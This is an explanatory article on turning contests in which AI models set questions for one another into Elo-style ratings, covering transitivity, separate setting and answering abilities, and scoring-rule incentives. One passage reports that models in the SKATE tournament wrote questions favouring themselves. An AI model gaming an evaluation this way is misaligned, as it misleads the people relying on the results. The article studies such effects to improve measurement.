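# Ratings from contests in which AI models question each other: when they are transitive and what they measure

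## How contests between models are turned into ratings

Most scores for AI models come from fixed tests, which count how many questions with known answers a model gets right. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups instead had models write questions for one another, recorded which model stumped which, and used a formula from chess and sport to turn the record into one rating per model. These ratings can be read like chess ratings, with a higher number meaning a better model and the gap showing how much better, only if the results fit together in certain ways, and real results may not.

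Contests between models exist because fixed tests are becoming less able to separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks for this problem, which it calls saturation. Its index compares the gap between first and fifth place with the expected measurement error, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but the evidence is weak because the sample included only four private benchmarks. Benchmarks that experts assembled were less saturated than others of similar age.

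Harder questions are the obvious remedy, but they are slow and expensive for people to write. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) says it is hard to produce new tests fast enough to keep up with new models because of the time and cost of building and verifying tasks. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, needed a prize pool of $500,000. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) compare that figure with the roughly $2,400 they spent on a tournament in which 18 models wrote the questions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure.

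An older way to compare experts, which needs no examiner, is to have them set problems for each other. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged the Venetian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia, and each man left thirty problems with a notary for the other to solve within fifty days. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems, and Fior solved none.

Henniger and Poesia base their test on this kind of duel, as do Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *MathDuels*. Such a test is attractive because it has no built-in ceiling. A stronger entrant can, at least in principle, set questions that the previous best entrant cannot answer.

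### The form of the contest

Each turn involves a setter, an answerer and a judge. The setter is a model that writes a question and must also supply the answer. The judge, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the question is valid, meaning that it is well posed and the setter's answer is correct. If the question fails, the organisers discard it, correct the answer key or give the turn to the opponent, depending on their rules. If it passes, the answerer attempts it without seeing the setter's answer, and the judge marks the attempt. The models then swap roles.

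In a duel, two models alternate like this for a fixed number of turns, and whichever has more points at the end wins. The Token Games uses duels, with Python puzzles as the questions. In a pool-wide round, every model writes a batch of questions and every other model attempts all of them. MathDuels uses this format, despite its name. A duel yields a win, a draw or a loss for one pair of models. A pool-wide round yields a grid of right and wrong answers, which can be used to calculate stump rates, the share of a setter's valid questions that a given answerer fails. Both kinds of result still have to be converted into a single number per model.

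### The Bradley-Terry formula and the Elo scale

The usual next step is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, presented in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength, say a for model A and b for model B, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

The odds are then a to b, so a model with three times its opponent's strength wins three contests for every one it loses. The formula uses no other information about the pair, such as their styles or the subjects in which one is weak.

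Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo designed for chess players, are logarithms of these strengths, stretched so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If d is A's rating minus B's rating,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%, or odds of ten to one. Because the formula uses only the difference d between two ratings, adding 500 points to every model's rating doesn't change these predictions. Henniger and Poesia fix one model's rating at 1000, while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which sets out the standard leaderboard procedure, uses 1500 as the base. A rating of 1300 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other ratings on the same list.

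The size of a rating gap also depends on what counts as one contest. Suppose A wins 55% of single turns against B, with no draws and each turn independent. If the organisers rate turns, A leads by 35 points. If they rate duels of fifteen turns, A wins about 65% of them and leads by 110. Both figures are correct, but gaps from contests of different lengths are not directly comparable.

The formula covers only wins and losses, so draws need a convention. Draws can be common in question-setting contests. In The Token Games, for example, a turn is a draw whenever the answerer solves a valid question. A draw is usually counted as half a win for each side. The formula then predicts an expected score, which is not quite the same as the chance of winning. A model that scores 64% over a hundred contests gets the same rating whether it had 64 wins and 36 losses or 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

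Chess organisations traditionally update ratings game by game:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

Here S is the score just obtained (1, ½ or 0), E is the expected score, and K sets the size of the step. Some AI leaderboards also update ratings this way. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, uses K = 4, and *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks models by how repetitive their prose is, uses K = 32 for its public voting.

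The problem with this method is that the ratings depend on the order of the contests. Suppose two models start at 1000, with K = 32, and play each other twice, winning once each. After the first contest, the winner rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. The second result then counts as a mild upset, worth about 17.5 points instead of 16, so the later winner finishes about three points ahead despite having the same record. One reason to accept this for chess players is that they improve, which makes their recent games better evidence of their ability. This reason doesn't apply to a model whose weights stay fixed, because the model doesn't change between contests.

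A batch fit avoids the problem by finding the ratings that make all the results, taken together, most probable. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks models on questions about scientific literature, and *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) both cite order-dependence as the reason for preferring a batch fit.

At the best fit, each model's predicted points, summed over all its contests, equal the points it scored, which makes small cases easy to work by hand. Suppose A, B and C play 100 contests per pair. A scores 75 points against B, B scores 75 against C, and A scores 90 against C. Odds of 75 to 25 are three to one, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(3), or 191 points. Trial ratings of 1191 for A, 1000 for B and 809 for C give A that lead over B, and B the same lead over C. A then leads C by 382 points, for which the formula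 predicts odds of nine to one, or 90 points out of 100. A's predicted total is 75 + 90 = 165, which equals its actual score. The totals for B and C also match, so these ratings are the best fit.

A model that has won every contest has no best rating, because a higher rating always fits its results slightly better. The leaderboard procedure in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* keeps the rating finite by including a small penalty on extreme strengths. An unbeaten model's rating therefore depends considerably on the size of the penalty.

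### A question as an opponent

For a grid of right and wrong answers the corresponding tool comes from educational testing. The Rasch model gives each answerer an ability s and each question a difficulty q, and assumes that

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − q)))

Xu and colleagues note that this is again the Bradley-Terry formula, with a question in place of one player. The answerer wins if it solves the question and loses to it otherwise. Multiplying s and q by 400/ln 10 (about 174) puts both on the Elo scale, where an answerer rated 400 points above a question's difficulty has a 91% chance of solving it.

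This formula has no term for the setter. Fitting it gives each answerer an ability and each question a difficulty, so the organisers need another rule to rate setters. Xu and colleagues rate each setter by the average difficulty of the questions it wrote. Anyone who wants one number per model must then choose how to weight the setting and answering scores, and the results don't determine those weights.

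The Rasch model is also as strict as the model it derives from. If one question is harder than another for one answerer, it must be harder for all. The Rasch model therefore does not fit a pool in which geometry questions are harder than probability questions for some models and easier for others.

### What the formula assumes about the results

Elo ratings assume much more than transitive results. Results can meet three increasingly strict conditions. In these conditions, "A's score against B" means A's expected share of the points.

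Results are weakly transitive if, whenever A scores at least half against B and B scores at least half against C, A also scores at least half against C. This is the usual meaning of "transitive", and it is violated by a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Strong transitivity also requires A's score against C to be at least as high as both A's score against B and B's score against C.

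Additivity is the strictest condition. It requires A's odds against C to equal A's odds against B multiplied by B's odds against C, which means that rating gaps on the Elo scale add up. A Bradley-Terry fit reproduces every result if and only if this condition holds. Additive results are always strongly transitive, and strongly transitive results are always weakly transitive, but neither implication holds in reverse.

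The table below gives five invented sets of results, in points per 100 contests, with the best-fitting ratings scaled to average 1000.

| A against B | B against C | A against C | Condition met | Ratings of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 90 | Additive | 1191, 1000, 809 |
| 75 | 75 | 80 | Strongly transitive, not additive | 1149, 1000, 851 |
| 75 | 75 | 60 | Weakly transitive only | 1086, 1000, 914 |
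| 55 | 95 | 55 | Weakly transitive only | 1026, 1103, 871 |
| 75 | 75 | 45 | None: a cycle | 1047, 1000, 953 |

When A takes only 60 points off C, rating gaps of 191 no longer fit the results, because they predict a total of 165 points for A, but A took only 135. Shrinking the gaps to 86 makes the predicted total match the actual one. The fitted ratings then predict 62 points for A against B, where A took 75, and 73 against C, where A took 60. They put the models in the right order, but their prediction for every pairing is off by 13 points.

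If A scores 60 points against C, no rising curve can match the results, because A's rating lead over C is larger than its lead over B but its score against C is lower. If A scored 80, some other rising curve could still match them.

In the fourth set of results, the fit gets even the order wrong. The set belongs to a family of examples in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023). A narrowly beats both B and C, and B beats C by a wide margin. These results contain no cycle, yet the fit rates B 77 points above A.

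B is rated above A because the best fit always orders models by total points when every pair plays equally often, and B has 140 points to A's 110. If B scores 95 points against C, B is rated above A whenever A scores below 65% against both opponents.

Bertrand and colleagues count this as a failure because the ratings predict the wrong winner when A meets B. The ratings are fair if they are meant to summarise performance against this field, since B does take more points from it. But most readers of a leaderboard assume the top model beats the others.

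### Why a ranking always comes out

In the last set of results, C beats A, yet the ratings put A first and C last, 94 rating points apart. They predict that A would take 63 points against C, but it took 45. The fit's output doesn't show this mismatch, because it contains only one number per model, and those numbers can always be ranked, whatever the contest results were.

In a perfectly even cycle of three models, each winner takes 75 points and each loser 25. Every model totals 100 points, so all three ratings are equal and the formula predicts an even contest for every pair. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that Elo has no predictive power in games like rock-paper-scissors. Three equal ratings at least look odd, whereas the lopsided cycle is harder to notice because its ratings look like an ordinary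 leaderboard.

Error bars do not reveal the problem either. SciArena recomputes its ratings on 100 random resamples of the votes to show how far luck may have moved each rating. With a million contests behind the lopsided cycle, the error bars around 1047, 1000 and 953 would shrink almost to nothing, but the prediction for A against C would still be 18 points out. Finding the cycle requires comparing the results of individual pairings with what the ratings predict.

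### Four questions about a rating

A published rating therefore doesn't show whether the order is consistent or the pool contains cycles. Even if the order is consistent, the gaps between ratings may not predict results, as in the table with scores of 75, 75 and 60. Anyone with the full record of contests, and enough contests per pair, can check both the order and the gaps.

The contest's results alone cannot show whether a rating reflects one capability that models also use outside the game. Ratings could be perfectly additive and still measure a knack for confusing opponents, or a mixture of skill at asking and answering questions that no other task requires.

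A rating's meaning may change with the judge and the opponents. A new judge may accept questions that the old one threw out. New opponents can matter just as much, because when results are not additive, every gap between ratings depends on which other models are in the pool. Removing C from the table with scores of 75, 75 and 60 raises A's lead over B from 86 points to 191, although neither model nor any result between them has changed.

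## When setting and answering are different abilities

An AI model may be good at writing hard questions but poor at answering them, or the reverse. In the simplest mathematical model with two separate abilities, a contest that mixes them produces no cycles, even though strong setters and strong answerers might seem to have the edge over different opponents. Only the gaps between ratings are misleading.

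### Two abilities, one order

Give each model i a setting strength sᵢ and an answering strength aᵢ. (The letter s stood for answering ability in the Rasch formula; that ability is now a.) Suppose the chance that i stumps j depends only on the difference between i's setting strength and j's answering strength:

P(i stumps j) = σ(sᵢ − aⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ rises steadily from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is zero.

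In a balanced duel both models set the same number of questions. Count one point per stump. Over a pair of turns, one in each role, i's expected margin over j is

margin = σ(sᵢ − aⱼ) − σ(sⱼ − aᵢ)

Because σ always rises, the margin is positive exactly when sᵢ − aⱼ is greater than sⱼ − aᵢ. Adding aᵢ + aⱼ to both sides turns this into

sᵢ + aᵢ > sⱼ + aⱼ

So i outscores j exactly when its setting and answering strengths add up to more than j's. These totals cannot form a cycle, because if A's total exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's, then A's exceeds C's. The same holds for whole duels if the turns are independent, because the model more likely to stump its opponent on each turn is also more likely to finish with more stumps.

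The argument requires only that σ is increasing, so it holds for any other increasing function. A perfectly transitive order is therefore no evidence that a contest measures a single ability. A model that sets questions well but answers badly can have the same total as one that answers well but sets badly, in which case the two draw every duel.

Results from only two models can't separate skill at setting questions from skill at answering them. If model i often stumps model j, i may write hard questions or j may answer badly. With three or more models, each setter faces several answerers, so the two skills can be estimated separately.

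### Why the gaps still mislead

Suppose model A has setting ability s = 2 and answering ability a = 0, B has s = −2 and a = 2, and C has s = 2 and a = −2. A's total is 2, and B and C each total 0.

| Pairing | First stumps second | Second stumps first | Margin | Difference in totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 2 |
| A against C | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 2 |
| B against C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 |

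B and C are level with each other, and A's total is higher than both by the same amount, but A's margin over B is nearly four times its margin over C. If the organisers rate single turns and count a solved question as a draw, A's results correspond to a lead of 67 Elo points over B and 18 over C.

Rewriting the margin shows where the difference comes from. Call s − a a model's lean towards setting. Let T be the difference between the two models' totals and L the average of their leans. Then

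margin = σ(L + T/2) − σ(L − T/2)

For a given T, the margin is largest when L is zero and shrinks as L rises or falls. When L is very high, the models stump each other almost every time, and when it is very low, they solve nearly everything. In both cases, neither model can outscore the other by much, however far apart their totals are.

A single number per model would predict the margins if every model had the same lean, because L would then be the same for all pairs. This condition is much stricter than requiring good setters to be good answerers. Even if the models ranked in the same order on both abilities, the gaps would still be misleading if the models were further apart in one ability than in the other.

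A Bradley-Terry fit can also get the order wrong here. If each pair plays equally often, C scores more in total than B because it loses to A more narrowly. The fit therefore rates C about 16 rating points above B, although the two are evenly matched head to head. Raising B's answering strength from 2 to 2.1 makes B the favourite against C, but the fit still puts C ahead. In the previous section's terms, two separate abilities guarantee only weak transitivity.

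### When the order can break too

The derivation holds only if both models set equally many questions. Suppose three identical models stump each other half the time, and A sets B ten questions for every five that B sets A. A then scores 5 points on average to B's 2.5. If B also sets C twice as many questions as C sets B, and C sets A twice as many as A sets C, the results form a cycle even though the models are identical.

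Invalid questions can upset the result in two ways. Some rules give the opponent a point for each invalid question, as The Token Games does. Each model's rate of invalid questions then affects the margin, and the total s + a no longer determines which model wins. Other rules discard invalid questions, so a model that sets more of them has fewer setting turns than its opponent. Comparing stump rates among valid questions, instead of counting stumps, fixes this second problem.

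The formula also assigns each setter one strength, as if all its questions were equally hard. This does no harm if every setter's questions vary around their average in the same way. If some setters write uniform questions and others mix very easy with very hard ones, cycles are possible even though each question obeys the Rasch model, as in this invented case:

| Model | Answering strength | Difficulty of its questions | Stumps A | Stumps B | Stumps C |
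|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | all 5 | – | 73% | 5% |
| B | 4 | 40% at 12, 60% at −4 | 41% | – | 39% |
| C | 8 | all 2 | 88% | 12% | – |

In this example, A outscores B, B outscores C, and C outscores A. B's hardest questions stump weak and strong answerers alike, while A's questions stump B but almost never C. The differences here are extreme, but setters in real contests also differ in how much their questions vary. Specialities can produce the same kind of cycle if A writes questions on B's weakest subject, B writes on C's, and C writes on A's.

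### When the best answerer isn't the leader

MathDuels, the pool-wide contest introduced earlier, shows how much the two abilities can differ in real models. Xu and colleagues entered 19 models from nine developers, including several at both high and low reasoning effort. Each model wrote 30 problems, five in each of six areas of mathematics. To produce each one, the model first wrote itself a prompt for a problem in the given area, then used the prompt to write a problem whose answer was a single mathematical expression, and finally wrote a harder variant.

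All the other models attempt the problem, and a program checks whether their answers are mathematically equivalent to the setter's. If any answer differs, a verifier, GPT-5.4 at high effort, examines the problem, the setter's answer and the competing attempts, then decides whether the problem has a unique, well-defined solution and, if so, which answer is correct. That answer becomes the key, even if the setter had a different one. The verifier excluded 11 of the 570 problems. The other 559, with 18 attempts each, produced 10,062 right or wrong answers for the Rasch fit.

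A setter's rating is the mean difficulty of its valid problems, with one safeguard. If the setter's own answer was wrong, the problem can't count as harder than the average of those it answered correctly. The overall rating gives setting and answering equal weight. Here are seven of the 19 models, with ranks in brackets:

| Model and effort | Answering | Setting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2214 (2) | 1624 (1) | 1919 (1) |
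| GPT-5.4, high | 2268 (1) | 1473 (2) | 1870 (2) |
| GPT-5.2, high | 2047 (3) | 1427 (3) | 1737 (3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 1944 (8) | 1401 (4) | 1673 (5) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1972 (5) | 1123 (13) | 1548 (9) |
| Grok 4.20, high | 1950 (7) | 1020 (19) | 1485 (12) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 1264 (19) | 1226 (8) | 1245 (19) |

GPT-5.4 is the best answerer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leads overall because its problems are much harder. Grok 4.20 is seventh at answering and last at setting problems. Gemini 3 Flash at low effort is last at answering, yet it sets harder problems than eleven other entrants.

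Whether Gemini or GPT-5.4 ranks higher depends on how setting and answering are weighted. If answering gets a share w of the weight, GPT-5.4 gains 54w from its lead in answering and loses 151(1 − w) from its deficit in setting. It moves ahead once w exceeds 151/205, or about 74%. Even at equal weights, Gemini's lead is uncertain because its 95% interval (1856 to 2000) overlaps GPT-5.4's (1798 to 1975).

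The derivation above gives one reason to weight setting and answering equally when predicting duels. The Rasch model puts ability and difficulty on one scale, so the overall rating is half of s + a, and that total determines who wins a balanced duel. For someone who only needs problems solved, setting ability doesn't matter and GPT-5.4 is the best choice.

Equal weights don't give the two roles equal influence on the ranking, however. Answering ratings span 1004 points and setting ratings only 604, so differences in answering tend to dominate the average. The overall order has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the answering order and 0.79 with the setting order. (A rank correlation of 1 means two identical orders, and 0 means no relation.)

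The low-effort entries allow a model to be compared with itself at different levels of effort. Higher effort helped three models more with answering than with setting. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's answering rating by 680 points and its setting rating by 175. The gains were 310 and 158 for GPT-5.4, and 354 and 127 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, gaining about 417 points in each role.

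One weakness of treating mean difficulty as a setting strength is that about 39% of the valid problems were solved by every answerer. The difficulty of such a problem, like the rating of an unbeaten model, depends on the size of the penalty on extreme values, and so does part of every setter's rating.

A setter's mean difficulty also doesn't show how much its problems vary. The published ratings imply that the other 18 models would solve about 72% of problems set exactly at Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean difficulty, but they solved only 62.9% of its actual problems, so its rating understates how often it stumps its opponents. A likely reason is that Gemini's problems had the widest spread of difficulty in the pool, and the hardest ones stump models that could solve one of average difficulty.

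### Fitting both strengths at once

Another approach is to include setting strength in the fit. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, designed for questions so hard that people can't supply a trusted answer key. An answer counts as correct if no other model can point to a specific error in it that judges confirm.

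Each of eight models wrote one question and answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 questions in all. The other seven models then looked for faults in each question and its answer, and the organisers dropped the question if judges upheld even one criticism of either. This stops a model from scoring with questions it can't answer itself.

Once a question passes the gate, the other models answer it, and the setter either accepts each answer or argues that it contains an error. The setter wins if the answerer gives up or if judges uphold the criticism. Panels of models judge the disputes, and people decide those that split the panel.

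All 44 questions from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale passed the gate. GPT-4o had 37 pass, Llama 4 Maverick 35, Phi-4 15 and GPT-3.5 only 8, so there is little evidence about the last two as setters.

For the 271 surviving questions, Marro and colleagues fitted a two-sided Bradley-Terry model. In the notation used here,

P(j's answer to question k from i succeeds) = σ(aⱼ − sᵢ − δₖ)

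This is the two-strength formula from the start of the section, written from the answerer's side, with an extra term δₖ for how much harder question k is than i's usual questions. As before, a penalty on extreme values keeps the ratings finite.

Setting strength here includes skill at finding errors, because a setter that overlooks a mistake loses the point. Marro and colleagues considered adding a third strength for fault-finding but rejected it because they couldn't identify it from the results. When an answer stands, either the question was easy or the setter missed an error, and the ratings would need opposite corrections in the two cases.

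To test the fit, they estimated the strengths from part of the questions and predicted the results on the rest. The predictions were right 92.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% when every attempt is given the same chance of success.

This improvement is less impressive than it looks because the pool contained four strong models and four much weaker ones, so a crude rule does nearly as well. The rule predicts that a weak model fails on a strong model's question and that every other attempt succeeds. Based on the published success rates, it is right 91.5% of the time, though it benefits from a grouping chosen after seeing the results.

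The fitted strengths do better at estimating how likely each result is. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted chances, was 0.061 for the two-strength model and 0.229 for the constant prediction. Predicting the average success rate for each combination of strong and weak models scores about 0.074, so the fit adds some information beyond the split into two groups, but the accuracy figure barely reflects it.

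In the paper's appendix, GPT-5.2 has the highest rating for setting questions, followed by Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o. The top four ratings differ mainly because of how often each model stumped the weaker ones. The four strong models failed only 19 of their 528 attempts at each other's questions, and 15 of those failures were on questions from GPT-5.2.

A single setting strength for each model doesn't fit even these results perfectly. Gemini's questions stumped GPT-4o and Llama more often than DeepSeek's did, so if one number were enough, they should also have been harder for GPT-5.2 and Claude. But those two answered all of Gemini's questions and together failed three times on DeepSeek's. Three failures are weak evidence, but this kind of mismatch appears when setters' questions vary in different ways.

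The same results contain a real example of misleading gaps. Llama 4 Maverick is better than GPT-4o at answering but worse at setting. The table shows each model's margin in percentage points against six shared opponents, calculated from the stump rates in both directions.

| Opponent | GPT-4o's margin | Llama 4 Maverick's margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −100 | −91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −98 | −80 |
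| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | −84 | −57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −73 | −41 |
| Phi-4 | −1 | +8 |
| GPT-3.5 | +50 | +20 |

Llama loses to the strong models, whose questions test its answering, by less than GPT-4o does. But GPT-4o's better questions give it a much larger margin than Llama's over GPT-3.5, a poor answerer. GPT-3.5 failed on 23 of GPT-4o's 37 questions and on 7 of Llama's 35. No single rating gap between GPT-4o and Llama can explain both patterns. Yet the head-to-head results across all eight models contain no cycle, as the two-strength model predicts, although several pairings are ties or nearly so.

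### How closely the two abilities go together

The distinction between setting and answering would matter less in practice if good setters were nearly always good answerers. Henniger and Poesia report a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two roles in The Token Games, Marro and colleagues report 0.69 in their contest, and the full MathDuels table gives 0.59.

| Contest | Models | What counts as good setting | Rank correlation, all models | Ten best answerers only |
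|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Token Games (Henniger and Poesia) | 18 | Share of all setting turns that stump the opponent | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking (Marro and colleagues) | 8 | Fitted strength, valid questions only | 0.69 | – |
| MathDuels (Xu and colleagues) | 19 | Mean difficulty of valid questions | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Part of the difference between 0.81 and 0.59 may come from how the contests score setting. In The Token Games, a puzzle that its own setter gets wrong counts as a failed setting turn. Setting well therefore requires some of the same skill as answering, which should raise the correlation. MathDuels leaves invalid problems out of the setting rating and only limits the credit for problems that the setter got wrong.

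Whether invalid puzzles count can change which model is rated the better setter. In The Token Games, Gemini 3 Flash stumped its opponents on 11.6% of its setting turns and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 13.3%. But 51.2% of Gemini's puzzles were invalid, so it stumped its opponents with about 24% of its valid ones. Opponents solved 82% of Claude's puzzles, so Claude stumped them with at most 18% of its valid ones. Gemini is therefore the better setter if only valid puzzles count. MathDuels, which counts only valid problems, also rates Gemini 3 Flash above Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a setter when both use high effort.

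The choice of models matters at least as much. Two entrants, Grok 4.20 and the low-effort Gemini 3 Flash, account for more than half of the disagreement between the two MathDuels rankings. Leaving them out raises the correlation to 0.79. Dropping the models whose ranks differ most always raises a correlation, so 0.79 isn't a better estimate, but the increase shows how much the correlation depends on two of the 19 entrants.

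In the Token Games pool, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder come last and second to last at both setting and solving puzzles. GPT-4o solved 20.8% of the valid puzzles it faced. Without these two models, the correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.73.

Restricting both contests to their ten best answerers reverses the comparison, as the last column of the table shows. A narrower range of ability usually weakens a correlation, because small differences and luck then affect the order more. In The Token Games, much of the overall correlation comes from the contrast between strong and weak models. Among the strong models, which readers of a leaderboard most want to compare, answering rank is a poor predictor of setting rank.

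Chance could also explain the whole difference. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 for MathDuels and 0.5 to 0.9 for The Token Games. With only eight models, the interval for Critique-Resilient Benchmarking runs from about zero to 0.9. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the approximation assumes the models are independent, and several are versions of the same system. The evidence supports a positive link between the roles across a broad range of models, but it doesn't establish that the link is stronger in one contest than in another.

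Henniger and Poesia also conclude that writing good puzzles is much harder than solving them. GPT-5.5, for instance, solved 97.6% of the valid puzzles it faced but won only 38.2% of its setting turns. These percentages are hard to compare because a setter wins a turn only if its opponent fails, so even an excellent setter would never win against perfect answerers.

### Whether setting strength belongs to the model

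Marro and colleagues warn against treating setting strength as an intrinsic capability outside their contest, because a model that produces harder questions isn't necessarily better in general. They think answering strength has a clearer meaning, since a model that answers complex questions well is, other things being equal, more capable.

Their checks suggest that setting strength mostly reflects the questions a model writes, although the method also mixes in its ability to find faults. With the later GPT-5.4 as a reference, all eight models agreed with its judgments of criticisms 88% to 96% of the time, while their share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. Fault-finding therefore seems to vary too little between models to explain large differences in setting strength.

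The instructions given to setters can matter as much as the model. Xu and colleagues tested their three-stage procedure on four of the strongest setters. When these models wrote problems in a single step, answerers got 5.1% of them wrong. This rose to 9.5% when the models wrote their own prompts first, and to 25.0% when they also used the stage that makes problems harder.

Going from 5.1% to 25.0% is a gain of roughly 317 Elo points in setting strength. That is about half the gap between the best and worst setters in MathDuels, and twice the setting lead that puts Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-5.4. A setting rating therefore describes a model together with a way of prompting it. A different prompting procedure might help some models more than others and change their order.

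One response is to let models write the questions but rate them only on their answers. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) did this with six models, which set each other multiple-choice questions about what a piece of code would output. It rated them with TrueSkill, which tracks an estimate of each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is.

Setting still affects these ratings, because every model also answers its own questions. The prompts encourage each model to write questions that it can answer and its rivals can't, and Gould and colleagues found that models can write questions that favour themselves. In a pool of six where each model sets equally often, a sixth of the questions that count towards a model's rating are its own. MathDuels avoids this by leaving out each model's attempts at its own problems.

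## What the scoring rule rewards: invalid, trick and secret-dependent questions

Setters try to ask questions that are too hard for their opponents, but the harder a question is, the more likely the setter is to get it wrong too. The scoring rule sets the penalty for that mistake, and changing the penalty can reorder a leaderboard or even create a cycle without any change in how well the models set or answer questions. A rule can also give points for questions that are hard for reasons unrelated to ability, such as needing information that only the setter has.

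### Puzzles that a program can check

In The Token Games, every question is a programming puzzle, a short Python function that takes one input, x, and returns true or false. The answerer must find an x that makes it return true. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one that returns true only for whole numbers between 10^18 and 10^60 that are both perfect squares and triangular numbers (sums of the form 1 + 2 + … + n). GPT-5.4 solved it with 2507180834294496361.

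In this format, running the function on the proposed answer is enough to judge it. Any x that works counts, even if it differs from the setter's.

On each turn, the setter writes a function, a sample solution and notes that the answerer never sees. The computer first runs the function on the sample solution. If the function doesn't return true, crashes or times out, the puzzle is invalid and the answerer gets a point without having to answer. Otherwise, the answerer tries the puzzle. The setter gets a point if the answerer fails, and neither model scores if the answerer succeeds. Both models see the duel's earlier puzzles and results, so a setter can make its next puzzle harder or easier.

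Henniger and Poesia ran every pairing of 18 models six times, three times with each model setting the first puzzle, for 918 duels in total. Each duel had 14 turns, so every model set seven puzzles per duel and 714 overall.

| Outcome of the turn | Puzzles | Share | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answerer solves the puzzle | 7,141 | 55.6% | Nobody |
| The puzzle is invalid | 3,621 | 28.2% | The answerer |
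| The puzzle stumps the answerer | 2,090 | 16.3% | The setter |

Only 5,711 turns produced a point, and 63% of those points came from invalid puzzles, so setters' mistakes contributed more to the scores than puzzles that beat an opponent.

The results were fairly stable when the same two models met again with the same one going first. Of the 306 such pairings, 61% ended the same way all three times, and each model won at least once in only 17.6%. Ranking the models separately in each of the tournament's three repetitions gives very similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.95, so luck explains little of the overall ranking. But a model's consistent habits, such as setting very easy puzzles, can make results just as repeatable as skill can.

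### Why a cautious setter can rank higher

GPT-5.5 at low effort answered puzzles better than Claude Haiku 4.5 and stumped its opponents more often, yet it finished 261 rating points lower. That gap predicts that Haiku would score about 82% in duels between them. The published counts show where each model's points came from.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rating (rank) | 1000 (11) | 739 (14) |
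| Share of valid puzzles solved | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Share of setting turns that stumped the opponent | 1.8% | 9.5% |
| Share of its own puzzles that were invalid | 3.2% | 66.4% |
| Points won by stumping opponents | 13 | 68 |
| Points won from opponents' invalid puzzles | 176 | 219 |
| Points lost by failing to answer | 164 | 53 |
| Points lost for its own invalid puzzles | 23 | 474 |
| Points won minus points lost | +2 | −240 |

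Haiku's opponents solved 678 of its 714 puzzles, but it lost nothing on those because a solved puzzle is a draw. GPT-5.5 at low effort gave away 474 points by posing invalid puzzles, far more than it gained from its better answers and harder puzzles.

If invalid puzzles had also counted as draws, GPT-5.5 at low effort would have finished 15 points ahead of its opponents and Haiku 151 points behind. Ranking all 18 models by that count moves GPT-5.5 at low effort from 14th to 9th and Haiku from 11th to 15th, while GPT-5.4 and the full-effort GPT-5.5 stay first and second. The penalty therefore matters most in the middle of the table, although models might have set different puzzles under a different rule.

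A little algebra shows when a hard puzzle is worth the risk. Let v be the chance that the puzzle is invalid and u the chance that it stumps the opponent if it is valid. The setter's expected gain from the turn is

(1 − v)u − v

This is positive only if u is greater than v/(1 − v). At the tournament's average invalid rate of 28.2%, a valid puzzle would have to stump the opponent more than 39% of the time. The actual average was 22.6%.

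A model that always set a trivial but valid puzzle would gain exactly zero from its setting turns, and ten of the 18 models did worse. With trivial puzzles and the same answering record, GPT-5.5 at low effort would have finished 166 points ahead of its opponents instead of 240 behind. The 166-point total lies between those of the models ranked seventh and eighth.

The instructions didn't suggest this strategy. Setters were told to make their puzzles as hard as they could and were warned of a penalty for a wrong sample solution, but they weren't told the size of the penalty or that an easy puzzle carried no penalty. Some of the difference between Haiku and GPT-5.5 at low effort may therefore come from how literally each followed the request for a hard puzzle.

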